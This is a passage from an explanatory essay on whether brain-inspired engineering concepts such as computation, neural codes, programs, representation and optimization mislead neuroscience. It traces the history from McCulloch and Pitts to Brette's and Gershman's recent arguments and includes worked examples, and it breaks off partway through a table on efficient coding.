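# Brain-inspired engineering as a source of misleading metaphors for the brain

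## Brain-inspired engineering and the objection to it

A machine, algorithm or equation is brain-inspired if its design took an idea from the brain, however loosely. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, are the best-known example. Neuroscientists in turn use these machines and equations to explain the brain, and they describe it in engineers' words, saying that it computes, stores information and runs algorithms on neural hardware.

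Critics object when people describe the brain in terms borrowed from devices it inspired. An engineer takes an idea from the brain, builds a device that solves an engineering problem, such as sorting photographs or multiplying large numbers quickly, and names its parts. Other people then apply those names to the brain, as though it faced the same problem and solved it with the same parts. That step needs evidence, which critics say is usually missing. In *The brain, in theory* (2026), the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette writes that engineers make artifacts for a purpose and to a plan, whereas no engineer made the brain.

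The dispute is over whether concepts from engineering mislead brain science and whether ideas from the brain help engineers build AI. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Engineers may use a false idea about neurons to build a program that classifies photographs well, and they may find nothing to build from a true theory of the brain.

Researchers already disagreed in 2012 about whether engineers should borrow ideas from the brain and whether neuroscientists should borrow ideas from computing. In one of two neighbouring essays in *Nature* for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that modelling brains and computers on each other had led researchers into an "intellectual cul-de-sac". In the other, Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, complained that AI researchers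 had mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithms. He added that trying to distil intelligence into an algorithm might be the best way to understand the mind.

### The artificial neuron

An artificial neural network consists of many copies of one small unit, the artificial neuron. With two inputs, its formula is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The inputs are the numbers x₁ and x₂. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each input counts, the bias b shifts the total up or down, and f is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for f is the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

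If w₁ = 2, w₂ = −3, b = 0.5, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the sum is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1, which the logistic function turns into about 0.73. Raising x₂ to 1 lowers the sum to −0.5 and the output to about 0.38. Someone thinking of brains would say that the second input inhibits the neuron.

A medical statistician could do the same arithmetic without thinking of brains at all. Let x₁ record whether a patient smokes and x₂ the hours of exercise the patient takes each day, and read y as the estimated probability of some disease. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Interviewed by Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan pointed out that the method dates from the 1950s, had nothing to do with neurons and is exactly the same piece of architecture. (The match is exact only when f is the logistic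 function. Many networks use a different f, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero, but the weighted sum stays.)

A network feeds the outputs of some units into the inputs of others, usually in layers. Without the nonlinear f, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Training a network means feeding it examples, measuring the error in its outputs and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce that error. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing how much each weight contributed to the error, works backwards from the output.

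A real neuron is a living cell that receives signals at synapses, its junctions with other cells, many of them on branches called dendrites. It sends out spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a long fibre, the axon, at speeds from under one to more than 150 metres per second. The cell cannot fire again for a moment after each spike. The formula has no spikes or dendrites and does not represent time. Researchers who apply it to the brain usually read y as a firing rate, the average number of spikes per second, and so assume that the exact timing of the spikes does not matter much.

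The formula also leaves out the chemistry, reducing a synapse to one number, w. The physiologist Dennis Bray, whose essay appeared beside those of Brooks and Hassabis, described a synapse as hundreds of different proteins in a tangle of interactions, and asked how a single line of code could represent it. Every scientific description leaves things out, and one number may be enough for a given purpose. But someone has to show that it is enough, and calling the unit a "neuron" doesn't show that.

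### Pipes, telegraphs and switchboards

People compared the brain with machines long before there were computers. *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (Cobb, 2021) traces these comparisons from the 1630s, when René Descartes suggested that the brain moved the body with fluid, the way hydraulics moved statues in Parisian parks. Researchers cut through nerves and found no such fluid.

The telegraph came next. From the late 1830s writers likened the nervous system to a telegraph and also called the telegraph the nervous system of the country. The inventor Alfred Smee meant the comparison literally, writing in 1850 that animals "really have electro-telegraphic communication". In 1863 the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz pointed out that the same telegraph wire can ring a bell, explode a mine or move a magnet, depending on the apparatus at its end. Helmholtz argued that perhaps all nerves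 likewise carry one kind of signal, and sensations differ because the brain interprets the signals differently.

Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the anatomist who did much to establish that the nervous system consists of separate cells, described single neurons in telegraph terms but rejected the telegraph as a metaphor for the whole brain. He objected in 1894 that a telegraph grid is rigid, whereas mental exercise can change a brain. The philosopher Henri Bergson compared the brain to a telephone exchange, which seemed to avoid this problem because an operator can route calls flexibly. But, as Cobb notes, this comparison is also flawed because a switchboard lacks even simple feedback loops.

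Matassi, Mishra and Martinez (2023) write in *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy* that every period has had its favourite metaphor for the brain. A much harsher commentary, *The brain and the computer*, adds radio command centres, holograms and spin glasses (a kind of disordered magnet) to the list, and calls the computer the "most grossly misleading metaphor of all". This history shows that a comparison can feel obvious to a whole generation only because the technology is new and impressive. It does not establish that the computer metaphor will fail as Descartes's pipes did, because the earlier metaphors were not all equally wrong. An experiment showed that the hydraulic theory was false, while the telegraph comparison was wrong about the brain's rigidity but helpful for understanding the signal.

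Cobb sees no sign that the "wiring diagram", a metaphor that came from the telegraph, has misled anyone, since every biologist knows that neurons are not wires. The computer is a harder case, because its designers built in some of its likeness to the brain from the start.

### McCulloch and Pitts

Warren McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts a young logician who had attended university classes without enrolling. Their starting point was that a neuron either fires or does not, just as a proposition is either true or false. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, turned this resemblance into mathematics with the help of five assumptions:

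- Firing is all-or-none.
- A fixed number of synapses must be active at nearly the same time to make a neuron fire, whatever happened earlier and wherever on the cell they lie.
- The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
- One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing absolutely.
- The connections never change.

Under these rules a neuron acts as a logic gate. In the notation used above, let f give 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5, the unit fires only if both inputs are active, which is logical "and". Doubling the weights lets either input fire the unit, which is "or". A large negative weight gives "not". McCulloch and Pitts could chain such units into a net for any logical statement about inputs a fixed number of steps in the past, provided that the statement is false when every input is inactive.

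McCulloch and Pitts tried their method on an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. Their net has a "heat" neuron that fires if the heat receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier and silent two steps earlier. The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor was active on both of the last two steps. The net reproduces the illusion, but they acknowledged that other nets would too. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, stresses that they offered theirs only as a possible mechanism.

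The paper is careful about learning but reckless in what it concludes about psychology. Real nervous systems learn, which violates the fifth assumption. McCulloch and Pitts dealt with this by proving that a fictitious net with fixed connections and extra loops could behave identically, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought learning itself was a lasting physical change. Yet a few pages later they concluded that the fundamental relations of all psychology are those of two-valued logic. That conclusion requires the five assumptions to hold for actual brains, which the proofs do not establish.

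McCulloch and Pitts also remarked that their nets, if supplied with a tape and the means to read and write on it, could compute anything computable by a Turing machine, Turing's abstract device for defining what a step-by-step procedure can calculate. According to Piccinini, they stated this result without proving it, and they expected a net without a tape to be weaker. Later writers often report, however, that McCulloch and Pitts proved their nets equal to Turing machines.

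Most neurophysiologists ignored the theory, and its inventors did not use it directly in their later experiments, but engineers and mathematicians took it up. John von Neumann was then helping to plan the EDVAC, an early computer that would hold its instructions in memory. In the "neuron analogy" section of *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), he followed McCulloch and Pitts in setting aside "the more complicated aspects of neuron functioning" and observed that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could imitate what remained. The report calls the machine's components "organs", gives it a "memory", and compares its input and output to sensory and motor neurons. The technique for building nets out of logical units became part of logic design, which engineers still use to lay out digital circuits. Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, trace both the digital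 computer and the artificial neural network to the 1943 paper.

The comparison reversed within a few years. By 1949 McCulloch was proposing to describe the brain in terms familiar to electrical engineers, treating the anatomy of the nervous system as a wiring diagram and the neuron as a relay in a computing machine. Gomez-Marin (2022) sums up the reversal in *Metaphors We Live By*: "Computers were like brains, then brains became computers." Piccinini finds it ironic that McCulloch and Pitts had simplified neurons so that logic and Turing machines could describe them, and people then cited the theory as evidence that the brain really is a computing mechanism. This evidence was circular because the theory's assumptions already treated neurons as computing devices.

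Von Neumann was more guarded. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he described natural organisms as generally much more complicated and much less well understood than artificial automata.

Everyday words have also passed from people to machines and then to the brain. A "computer" was originally a person who did calculations, and "memory" was something people had. Engineers applied both words to machines, and neuroscientists then borrowed them from machines to describe the brain. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, argue that this comparison is unusual among metaphors because its two directions get mixed up. "Love is a journey" and "a journey is love" mean quite different things, but speakers switch between "the brain is a computer" and "a computer is a brain" and hardly notice.

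### Metaphor, analogy and model

Whether a comparison misleads depends largely on its kind. An analogy makes the comparison openly, while a metaphor describes one thing in the vocabulary of another without stating which features the two share. Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, observes that neuroscientists seldom write that the brain is like a computer. They write instead about neural codes or the algorithms of decision-making. These terms imply the comparison without stating it, so readers cannot tell how far the likeness is supposed to extend.

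An explicit analogy can be checked part by part. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) gives the example of electric current, which people often reason about as if it were flowing water. Pressure corresponds to voltage, the rate of flow to current, and a narrow pipe to a resistor. The causal relations also match, since a narrower pipe passes less water just as a larger resistance passes less current. The analogy has a definite limit, because water pours out of a full pipe when it is cut, whereas current stops when a wire is cut.

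Unlike a metaphor, a model comes with a statement of which features it shares with its target, and experimenters can test it on those features. Piccinini recounts that Nicolas Rashevsky, the physicist who led the Chicago group in which Pitts learned mathematical biology, defended drastic simplification on these grounds. Physicists began by treating gas molecules as elastic billiard balls and refined the picture later. The simplification was acceptable, even though molecules are not balls, because the theory made predictions that physicists could check by measuring gases.

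The artificial neuron can serve as a metaphor, an analogy or a model. It is a harmless metaphor when it names a unit in an image recogniser. A researcher who says that w stands for the strength of a synapse and y for a firing rate is drawing an analogy. The claim that a particular cell's firing rate follows the weighted sum of its inputs is a model, which recordings from the cell can refute. The 1943 theory was not a model in this sense, because it made no testable predictions about observable neural activity. The critics' objection is most serious when a machine's success makes a metaphor sound like a model that someone has tested on brains.

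David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT, supplied the usual way of sorting out what a machine and a brain might share. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four nearly independent levels of description, which became three in his 1982 book *Vision*. *Computational, algorithmic, and implementation level analyses of information processing systems* sets out the later version. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and how the system represents information. The implementation level concerns the physical parts.

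Von Neumann's report contains a good example of the pattern Marr described, in which the problem determines the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. The report compares two ways to multiply two eight-digit numbers. The decimal method pairs 8 digits with 8, which takes 64 steps but requires a multiplication table. The binary method pairs 27 digits with 27, which takes 729 simpler steps and needs no table. Von Neumann estimated that the binary method would take 1,000 to 1,500 steps with collecting and carrying included, or at least ten seconds with telegraph relays and about a millisecond with vacuum tubes. A slow machine therefore needs shortcuts that a fast one can do without.

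A brain and a machine can therefore agree at one level and differ at another. An artificial network might solve the same problem as part of the visual system by a different procedure, or use a similar procedure in very different material. The objection to brain-inspired engineering applies to all three levels but is strongest at the first. Von Neumann knew that the EDVAC had to multiply because its builders wanted it to. Neuroscientists have to infer what a brain is for from behaviour, anatomy and evolutionary history, and a machine borrowed as a model comes with a purpose already specified. Marr, a leading proponent of computational thinking in brain science, accepted that the brain is in a sense a computer but held that "to say this without qualification is misleading", a remark that Brette quotes in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*.

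## The case that engineering concepts mislead brain science

Artificial neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had by then turned to studying the brain. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) granted that the new algorithms had "remarkable properties" and seemed to promise a fresh approach to the brain. But he objected that most of the networks were "unrealistic in important respects", including the poor fit between backpropagation and the anatomy of real neurons, and their performance did not settle whether they worked as the brain does.

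In a 1993 Web of Stories recording, *Understanding the brain through reverse engineering*, Crick explained why machines are easier to understand than brains. The principle of internal combustion is simple, he said, but a modern car is full of gadgets. People know roughly what each gadget does because people designed it, and if the car suddenly gets very loud, the muffler has probably failed. Nobody has a comparable list of parts and their functions for the brain. Crick compared brain researchers to a firm that takes apart a rival's product, but one from a "foreign culture". Then he corrected himself, because "there weren't even any ideas which produced the brain". The firm can at least assume that its rival included most of the parts for a reason.

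Crick didn't object to borrowing ideas from other fields, but he also complained about how theorists from those fields approached the brain. In Web of Stories' *Interest in the brain generates many questionable theories*, also recorded in 1993, he described, in what he admitted was a caricature, a physicist who learns a little about the brain, produces a theory because the idea is pretty, and doesn't much care how anyone would test it. He allowed that some of these theories would turn out useful, but said there was "an awful lot of noise among the good stuff". He doubted that brains work the way people program a home computer and thought ideas from parallel networks were more promising, though he added that nobody could yet be sure.

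### Brooks and the closed circle

In 2012, Rodney Brooks complained of a "cul-de-sac" in which computing and brain science borrow from each other in a circle. He traces the circle to 1936, when Turing modeled a person calculating with pencil and paper as a machine that manipulates symbols on an endless tape. McCulloch and Pitts then modeled neurons as logical devices, and computational neuroscientists went on to assume that the brain is a computer of Turing's kind. As a result, anyone who now studies the brain for hints on how to build an intelligent machine finds a description that originally came from machines.

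Brooks thought this description leaves something out. Turing defined computation as taking in one whole number and producing another. An animal has to respond to varied stimuli over long periods, and its responses change what it meets next. A social insect, for example, behaves differently depending on the nest it and its siblings have built.

Circular borrowing is not in itself an error, since somebody could test the description at any point. The insect example also doesn't show that living things do something computers can't, because a robot running ordinary software also moves, changes what its camera sees and responds again. The example does count against describing a brain only as a device for turning inputs into outputs, because that description leaves out how an animal's actions change its next inputs. Brooks had no new model to offer, and said that finding one would take "some brave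 and bright souls".

### Brette's argument

Romain Brette has made the most detailed attempt to say what is wrong with the borrowed concepts. His view is less sweeping than the cover of his book suggests. In an interview with Brain Inspired host Paul Middlebrooks, *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), he said that engineering analogies have been useful in studying the brain but have limits, and that some concepts suit the brain worse than others.

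Brette (2026), in *Brains beyond computers*, builds on the contrast between manufactured machines and living organisms. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Engineers use knowledge to build artifacts for a purpose, following a plan.
2. Evolution produced the brain without knowledge, purpose or plan.
3. People who speak of programs, codes, representations and optimization imply that somebody writes the instructions, reads the message, interprets the symbol or sets the target.
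4. Nobody does any of this for a brain.
5. These words are therefore not literally true of the brain, and scientists who use them bring in false assumptions.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that brains evolved. The difficulty is that natural selection can produce organs that look as though someone had designed them for a purpose. Suppose that two strains of a single-celled organism reproduce by dividing, and that one strain has a slightly better light sensor and so leaves 2 per cent more descendants per generation. The ratio of the better strain to the other then grows as

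R(t) = R(0) × 1.02ᵗ

where t counts generations. If the better strain starts out at 1 cell to 99, it outnumbers the other by 99 to 1 after about 464 generations. No cell aimed at better sensing. If the same thing happens with one small improvement after another, the result may be an excellent sensor.

New parts can arise without a plan too. The physicist John Hopfield, best known for a network model of memory, described one way this happens in AI Podcast Clips' *Biological versus Artificial Neural Networks (John Hopfield)*. An organism ends up with two copies of a gene. One copy keeps making the old protein, so the other can change. If the changed protein happens to help a chemical reaction, evolution slowly improves it.

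Biologists can say that the heart is for pumping blood, meaning that hearts exist today because the hearts of ancestors pumped blood. A heart is literally a pump, though no engineer designed it. So the fact that nobody engineered the brain does not by itself show that engineering concepts don't apply to it. Brette has to defend the narrower claim that particular concepts require a person in a role that natural selection cannot fill.

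Defenders of engineering concepts cannot justify them by appealing to natural selection in general. In the 1993 recording, Crick was asked about people who prefer the argument from design. He conceded that biologists often have to do some hand-waving about what selection could have done, and said that only cases worked out in detail would answer the doubters. A neuroscientist who says that a circuit is "for" locating sounds needs to provide the same kind of detail.

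### Program

*Brains as Computers* defines a program as a set of explicit instructions that fully specify a system's behaviour in advance, and a computer as something a user can program. A computer must therefore have software that is separate from the fixed machinery that runs it, and someone must be able to change that software at will.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought the brain meets both conditions, because he believed the mind programs it. Most neuroscientists reject this division of mind from brain, so they need to identify something else that programs the brain.

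Brette rejects the idea that evolution programs the brain. He argues that the genome specifies proteins and constrains how the embryo develops, but contains no list of synaptic weights or even a coarse map of brain areas. A mutation might make the whole brain grow larger or fold differently, but it doesn't add a connection between two chosen neurons. He calls treating evolution as programming "intelligent design, not Darwinism", because programming means laying down instructions with a goal in view.

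Brette also argues that the brain does not program itself when it changes its own synapses as it learns, because these changes follow their own rules, whereas a user can load any program onto a computer. A cat cannot program itself to play chess, even if an imaginary surgeon could rewire its brain to do so.

He also explains why the idea is so tempting. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of their units can implement any logical function, but only if somebody sets the weights. A heap of transistors could do the same if somebody wired it suitably, but nobody calls the heap a computer. In the formal network, the modeller chooses to treat the weights as parameters, fixed while the network runs, and the activities as variables. In a brain, the weights change too, and no user sets them.

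Part of this argument goes too far. A synapse that takes an hour to change is practically constant during a glance that lasts a fifth of a second, so a modeller who holds its weight fixed is relying on a real difference in speed. Some synapses change within a fraction of a second, and the approximation fails for those. Brette himself calls an enzyme a "constraint" because it makes a reaction possible and comes out unchanged, and a slow synapse plays much the same role in fast neural activity.

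He has also changed his position on people. In 2022 he allowed that an educated person working through a multiplication might "literally and trivially" be a computer. In the 2026 book he denies that a brain or a person can literally be a computer, because neither is programmable. The earlier view seems better, since people do follow written instructions. But accepting it is a small concession, because following written instructions is only one of the things people do. The point about evolution holds up well. Selection can explain why a circuit is useful even if the circuit contains no instructions.

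### Why a simulation can mislead

Many neuroscientists would give up the word "program" but keep "algorithm" or "computation". Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap defend a broad definition of "computer" under which the brain is literally one. Brette's question is then whether the brain works through a sequence of elementary steps, which is what computer scientists mean by an algorithm.

His favourite contrast is with the planets, which obey laws but don't carry out steps. The same goes for the voltage across a neuron's membrane. A very simple equation for it is

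τ dV/dt = −V + RI

where V is the voltage measured from rest, I the current flowing in, R the membrane's resistance and τ a time constant. A computer can solve this approximately by repeating a small update. With τ = 10 milliseconds, RI = 10 millivolts and steps of 1 millisecond, the computed voltage goes from 0 to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71 millivolts. These steps belong to the simulation. The membrane's voltage rises smoothly and would rise in the same way if nobody had invented arithmetic. That someone can calculate what a neuron does is no evidence that the neuron calculates.

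In the interview, Brette also draws on the history of computing to argue that not everything is a computer. If everything were, Turing and von Neumann could have simply interpreted a rock as one instead of designing a machine. Turing's human calculator needed paper because what the person wrote on it stayed the same until the person changed it. Electrical signals fluctuate, so engineers had to invent the flip-flop, a circuit with two stable states that can hold one binary digit, and time the machine so that its circuits communicate only after settling. Neurons, by contrast, influence one another without waiting to settle.

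This shows that fluctuating matter doesn't compute automatically, but, as Brette acknowledges, it doesn't rule out computation in brains. He grants that stable states can emerge from a fluctuating system, just as a flip-flop emerges from unstable electrical parts. Experiments must therefore determine whether a particular brain circuit has such states and uses them as intermediate results.

He makes a similar point about riding a bicycle. "Push with the left foot, push with the right foot, repeat" looks like an algorithm, but a child who follows it will fall off. Cognitivists, who hold that all thinking and skilled behaviour is computation, reply that unconscious computations keep an experienced rider upright. They may be right, but this is a theory that people too often treat as an observation.

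### Code

Neuroscientists often report that a neuron "encodes" a feature of the world, such as the position of a sound. Usually they have varied the position, recorded the neuron's responses and plotted a tuning curve. In *Epistemology*, an overview of his work on these questions, Brette objects that a tuning curve measures only how sensitive the neuron is to position. For the neuron to encode position, its response must also stay the same when other things change.

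An invented example makes the difference clear. Suppose that a neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, is

r₁ = 20 + θ/4 + (L − 50)

where θ is the angle of the sound in degrees to the right and L its loudness in decibels. A sound of 50 decibels at 40 degrees produces a rate of 30. A sound of 60 decibels from straight ahead also produces 30. An experimenter who never varied the loudness would find a neat tuning curve, yet nobody could work out the position from this neuron alone.

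A second neuron can solve this problem. If its rate is r₂ = 20 − θ/4 + (L − 50), then r₁ − r₂ = θ/2 at any loudness. A third neuron, excited by the first and inhibited by the second, could therefore respond to position alone. Brette's objection on this point thus applies more to claims about single neurons than to claims about groups of them.

He has two further objections that a second neuron doesn't remove. One is that experimenters establish codes in very simple situations. The formula above covers only a single sound source, but an animal also has to deal with silence, wind noise and two sources at once.

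His other objection is that a code needs a reader. A person can read a page at any pace without changing it, but a neuron reacts to spikes as they arrive, and its own state changes in the process. It is the experimenter, who knows where the loudspeaker is, who translates a firing rate into "40 degrees".

Brette uses the heart to show how the concept of encoding can mislead. Heart rate rises with running speed, while the exact timing of the heart cells' firing varies from trial to trial, so by the usual criteria the heart "encodes" running speed in a firing rate. But the heart beats because its muscle cells are precisely coordinated in time, a cause that a researcher who looked only for correlations would overlook.

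Experimenters can meet this objection by finding out what effect the spikes have. If the third neuron in the example drives muscles that turn the head towards the sound, and the head turns the wrong way when an experimenter disturbs that neuron, then the rest of the animal depends on the signal whether or not anyone is watching. The word "code" does no harm in such a case. Brette wants research of this kind, which includes the senses, the actions and the environment. He complains that in sound localisation, his former field, rival theories of the code have persisted because each side can interpret the same data in its own way.

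### Representation

A representation is about something and can be wrong, as when a map puts a river in the wrong place. A footprint is only a trace of a boot. Brette accuses neuroscientists of confusing the two. They begin with the everyday fact that people learn about the world by looking, and infer that the brain must contain information about the world. Then they measure a correlation between a stimulus and some spikes and call it information. He finds this confusion in Marr's *Vision*. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of information, had said explicitly that his concept had nothing to do with meaning.

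Defenders of representation have a good reply based on natural selection. An owl that strikes where there is no mouse has made a mistake and goes hungry. Owls whose brains steered them to the right spot left more descendants. The animal's life therefore provides a standard of success and failure that does not depend on the experimenter, and a pattern of brain activity that steers the strike can be right or wrong by that standard.

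Brette can accept much of this. In the Brain Inspired interview he says that the whole system, never a neuron, informs itself. The remaining dispute is whether one may assign the owl's knowledge to some part of its brain, which depends on how separable that part is. Calling the activity of a group of neurons a representation of the mouse's position is reasonable shorthand if the group steers the strike in the same way across many situations, but misleading if the steering depends on posture, movement and the rest of the brain in ways that nobody can separate.

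### Optimization

To optimize is to pick the option that scores best on a stated measure. Engineers who train an artificial neural network choose the measure, usually the size of its errors, before training begins. Brette lists optimization among the engineering concepts underlying brain theory and rejects the picture of the brain as "an optimized assembly of machine components". His general argument applies to optimization because evolution has no goals fixed in advance, so nobody chose a measure for the brain.

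*Francesco Battaglia*, a page from the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, also questions the conventional picture of the brain as a machine that produces results "optimal" by some objective criterion and in which every part serves a specific function.

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which looks like a measure, but it compares only the variants that exist, in their current surroundings, and it has to work with existing bodies. The human retina has a blind spot, a patch without light-sensitive cells, because the optic nerve has to pass through somewhere. Brette mentions it to show that a feature can result from how the body develops without the genome encoding it. The blind spot is also a reason not to expect every feature to be the best solution to some problem, because it does nothing for vision.

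Hopfield adds that evolution also exploits accidents. If a molecule or cell has a quirk, he says, evolution can "make it into a useful feature rather than a glitch". For instance, neurons that fire at similar rates may synchronize. Hopfield compares this with London's Millennium Bridge, where pedestrians came to walk in time with the bridge's swaying and made it worse. The engineers had thought of walking as a series of steps and forgotten that left and right feet push in different directions. They had good reason to remove the swaying, but evolution could use the synchrony in a brain because other cells can detect when many neurons fire together.

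Engineers who idealise the neuron tend to leave out this kind of detail, which the brain may depend on. Hopfield calls synchrony a possible "computational feature", so he isn't denying that the brain computes. But his remark undermines the assumption that one can tell in advance which properties of a neuron are only implementation details.

The reply that selection produces design without a designer supports optimization more than it supports Brette's other three targets. A researcher can propose that selection has pushed a circuit towards using little energy, for example, then work out the best circuit within stated limits and compare it with the real one. The claim is then a model that the comparison can show to be wrong. It becomes a metaphor again if the researcher keeps adjusting the measure until whatever the brain does counts as optimal.

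### A community of living cells

Instead of a machine, Brette pictures the brain as a community of living cells that organizes itself as it develops. Unlike an engineer's component, a neuron has to keep itself alive, as did the free-living single cells it descends from, which had to find food, escape predators and cope with change. It survives by continually rebuilding itself. According to Brette, the proteins in a mouse's hippocampus have a half-life of about a week, so only about 5 per cent of them would be left after a month. In his view, cognition is the collective behaviour of such cells, and nobody arranges their operations in sequence.

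Brette's own experimental subject is *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that swims by beating hairlike cilia. When it bumps into an obstacle, the contact shifts its membrane voltage, and a large enough shift sets off a spike. The spike reverses the beat of the cilia, and the cell backs away, then swims off in a new direction. A touch at the rear shifts the voltage the other way and makes the cell swim faster. Brette doesn't have to decide what the spike "means", because he can trace how a stimulus triggers it, how it changes the cell's movement, and how that movement leads to the next stimulus.

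*Paramecium* also supports what he says about genomes. Two cells that come together to mate sometimes fail to separate and fuse into a double cell with two mouths. It then divides into more double cells, although its genome is the same as a normal cell's. New cilia line up with the old ones, and when experimenters turned some of the cilia round, the reversed pattern persisted in the cell's descendants. So the genome limits which forms are possible, but the cell's existing structure helps determine which form appears. Researchers who treat a genome as a blueprint, let alone a program, would not expect this.

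"Community" is also a metaphor, taken from human society, and needs the same scrutiny as "computer". It implies that the members have their own interests, which fits *Paramecium* well but a neuron less obviously, since a neuron cannot leave the body and reproduce elsewhere.

Reviewers in 2026 took the criticism seriously. According to the publisher of Brette's book, Àlex Gómez-Marín, who had already attacked the brain-computer circle in 2022, wrote in *Nature* that it "challenges ossified theoretical frameworks that limit progress in the field". The philosopher Tim Crane, in the *Times Literary Supplement*, found that Brette argues powerfully against the idea that the brain is literally a computer. Wang Xie, who reported Crane's verdict for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?", 2026), was more sceptical. Researchers have not settled the matter. In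 December, two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026) whether anyone should use the word "computation" for brain activity at all.

Wang objects that Brette can hardly offer a working replacement. Scientists study things by building models with parts they can separate and control, and anything with such parts looks like a machine. Once researchers take the living community apart, they have a machine again. Wang sees the danger in treating the brain *only* as a machine. Wang also thinks Brette is criticizing the computer of 1958, with its user and addressed memory, while today's AI systems are becoming harder for their own makers to explain.

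The first objection conflates models with machines. Astronomers use separable, controllable models of the solar system without supposing that it is a machine, and Brette models *Paramecium* with equations for its electrical activity and movement. But Wang is right about how much work remains. Middlebrooks, who largely agrees with Brette, told him that the critique can leave neuroscientists feeling paralysed, and asked what those who still want to study large brains should do. Brette answered that they should begin with the single cell, understood as a living thing in its own right. In *Paramecium*, one cell does both the sensing and the swimming, so researchers can link its spikes directly to what the organism does. No single neuron's spikes amount to a behaviour in a large brain, and researchers still have to explain how billions of cells together turn a head towards a sound.

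## The case that brain science needs engineering and mathematics

Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, doubts that anyone could get such an explanation from recordings alone. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024), he argues that researchers can't simply read principles off the data. They have to know what kind of structure they are looking for, so they need a theory before they start, and many of the most influential theories used mathematics developed in other fields. Shannon's information theory led to models of how the senses encode information efficiently. Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal down into waves, led to an account of how visual neurons respond to coarse and fine patterns. Models of memory came from statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, and models of how evidence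 builds up before a choice came from statistical decision theory.

### No innocent eye

The art critic John Ruskin advised painters in 1857 to recover the "innocent eye" of an infant, who sees patches of colour without knowing what they stand for. Sunlit grass can look yellow, but adults see green because they know grass is green. Gershman (2021) complains in *Just looking* that neuroscientists have long given their students similar advice. Cajal, for instance, told young researchers that "hypotheses come and go but data remain".

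A famous discovery by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel seems to support Cajal. They were recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex while projecting spots from glass slides, and for hours the cell did not respond to anything they showed. Then it fired vigorously as they inserted a slide, because the edge of the glass cast a faint moving shadow. Gershman replies that Hubel and Wiesel could recognize a response to edges only because they already had the concept of an edge.

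They also found that lengthening an edge beyond a certain point made such cells fire less, which the concept of an edge detector did not explain. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that the cells signal prediction errors. Each piece of a long edge is easy to predict from the rest, so it causes little error. Rao and Ballard trained a simple network to predict its visual input, and its units came to respond to edges and to fire less for long ones, though nobody had built in either property.

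This story supports only part of Gershman's case. Hubel and Wiesel expected cells to respond to spots and found that they responded to edges, so data can overturn what researchers expect. They also reported the finding about long edges three decades before Rao and Ballard explained it, but it remained a curiosity until there was a theory to account for it.

Some researchers hope that statistical software can analyze brain data without the preconceptions of a human observer. In one study that Gershman discusses, a program sorted the responses of human auditory cortex into six profiles without any instructions about what to find. Four profiles followed acoustic features such as pitch, one followed speech, and one followed music. The researchers could trust these profiles because they recognized them. If the profiles had been unfamiliar, the researchers could not have distinguished a discovery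 from a meaningless result. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried such methods on a microprocessor, whose workings engineers already understand. The methods found patterns in its activity but did not reveal how it works.

Gershman's argument shows that theory has to come from somewhere, but it need not come from engineering. *Brains as Computers* mentions the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The model is entirely mathematical but contains no algorithm. Brette models *Paramecium* in a similar way. He and Gershman therefore agree that brain science needs mathematics, but disagree about which borrowed ideas it should use.

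### Efficient coding

The theory of efficient coding is a borrowed idea that has done well in tests. A neuron can produce only a limited number of distinguishable firing rates. According to the theory, to lose as little information as possible, it should give more of these rates to common inputs than to rare ones.

Suppose a neuron in the eye can fire at four distinguishable rates and brightness comes in eight levels. The table gives the number of times each level occurs in 32 typical glimpses, along with two ways of assigning firing rates, in spikes per second, to the levels.

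| Brightness level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpses out of 32 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Even spacing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Efficient spacing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

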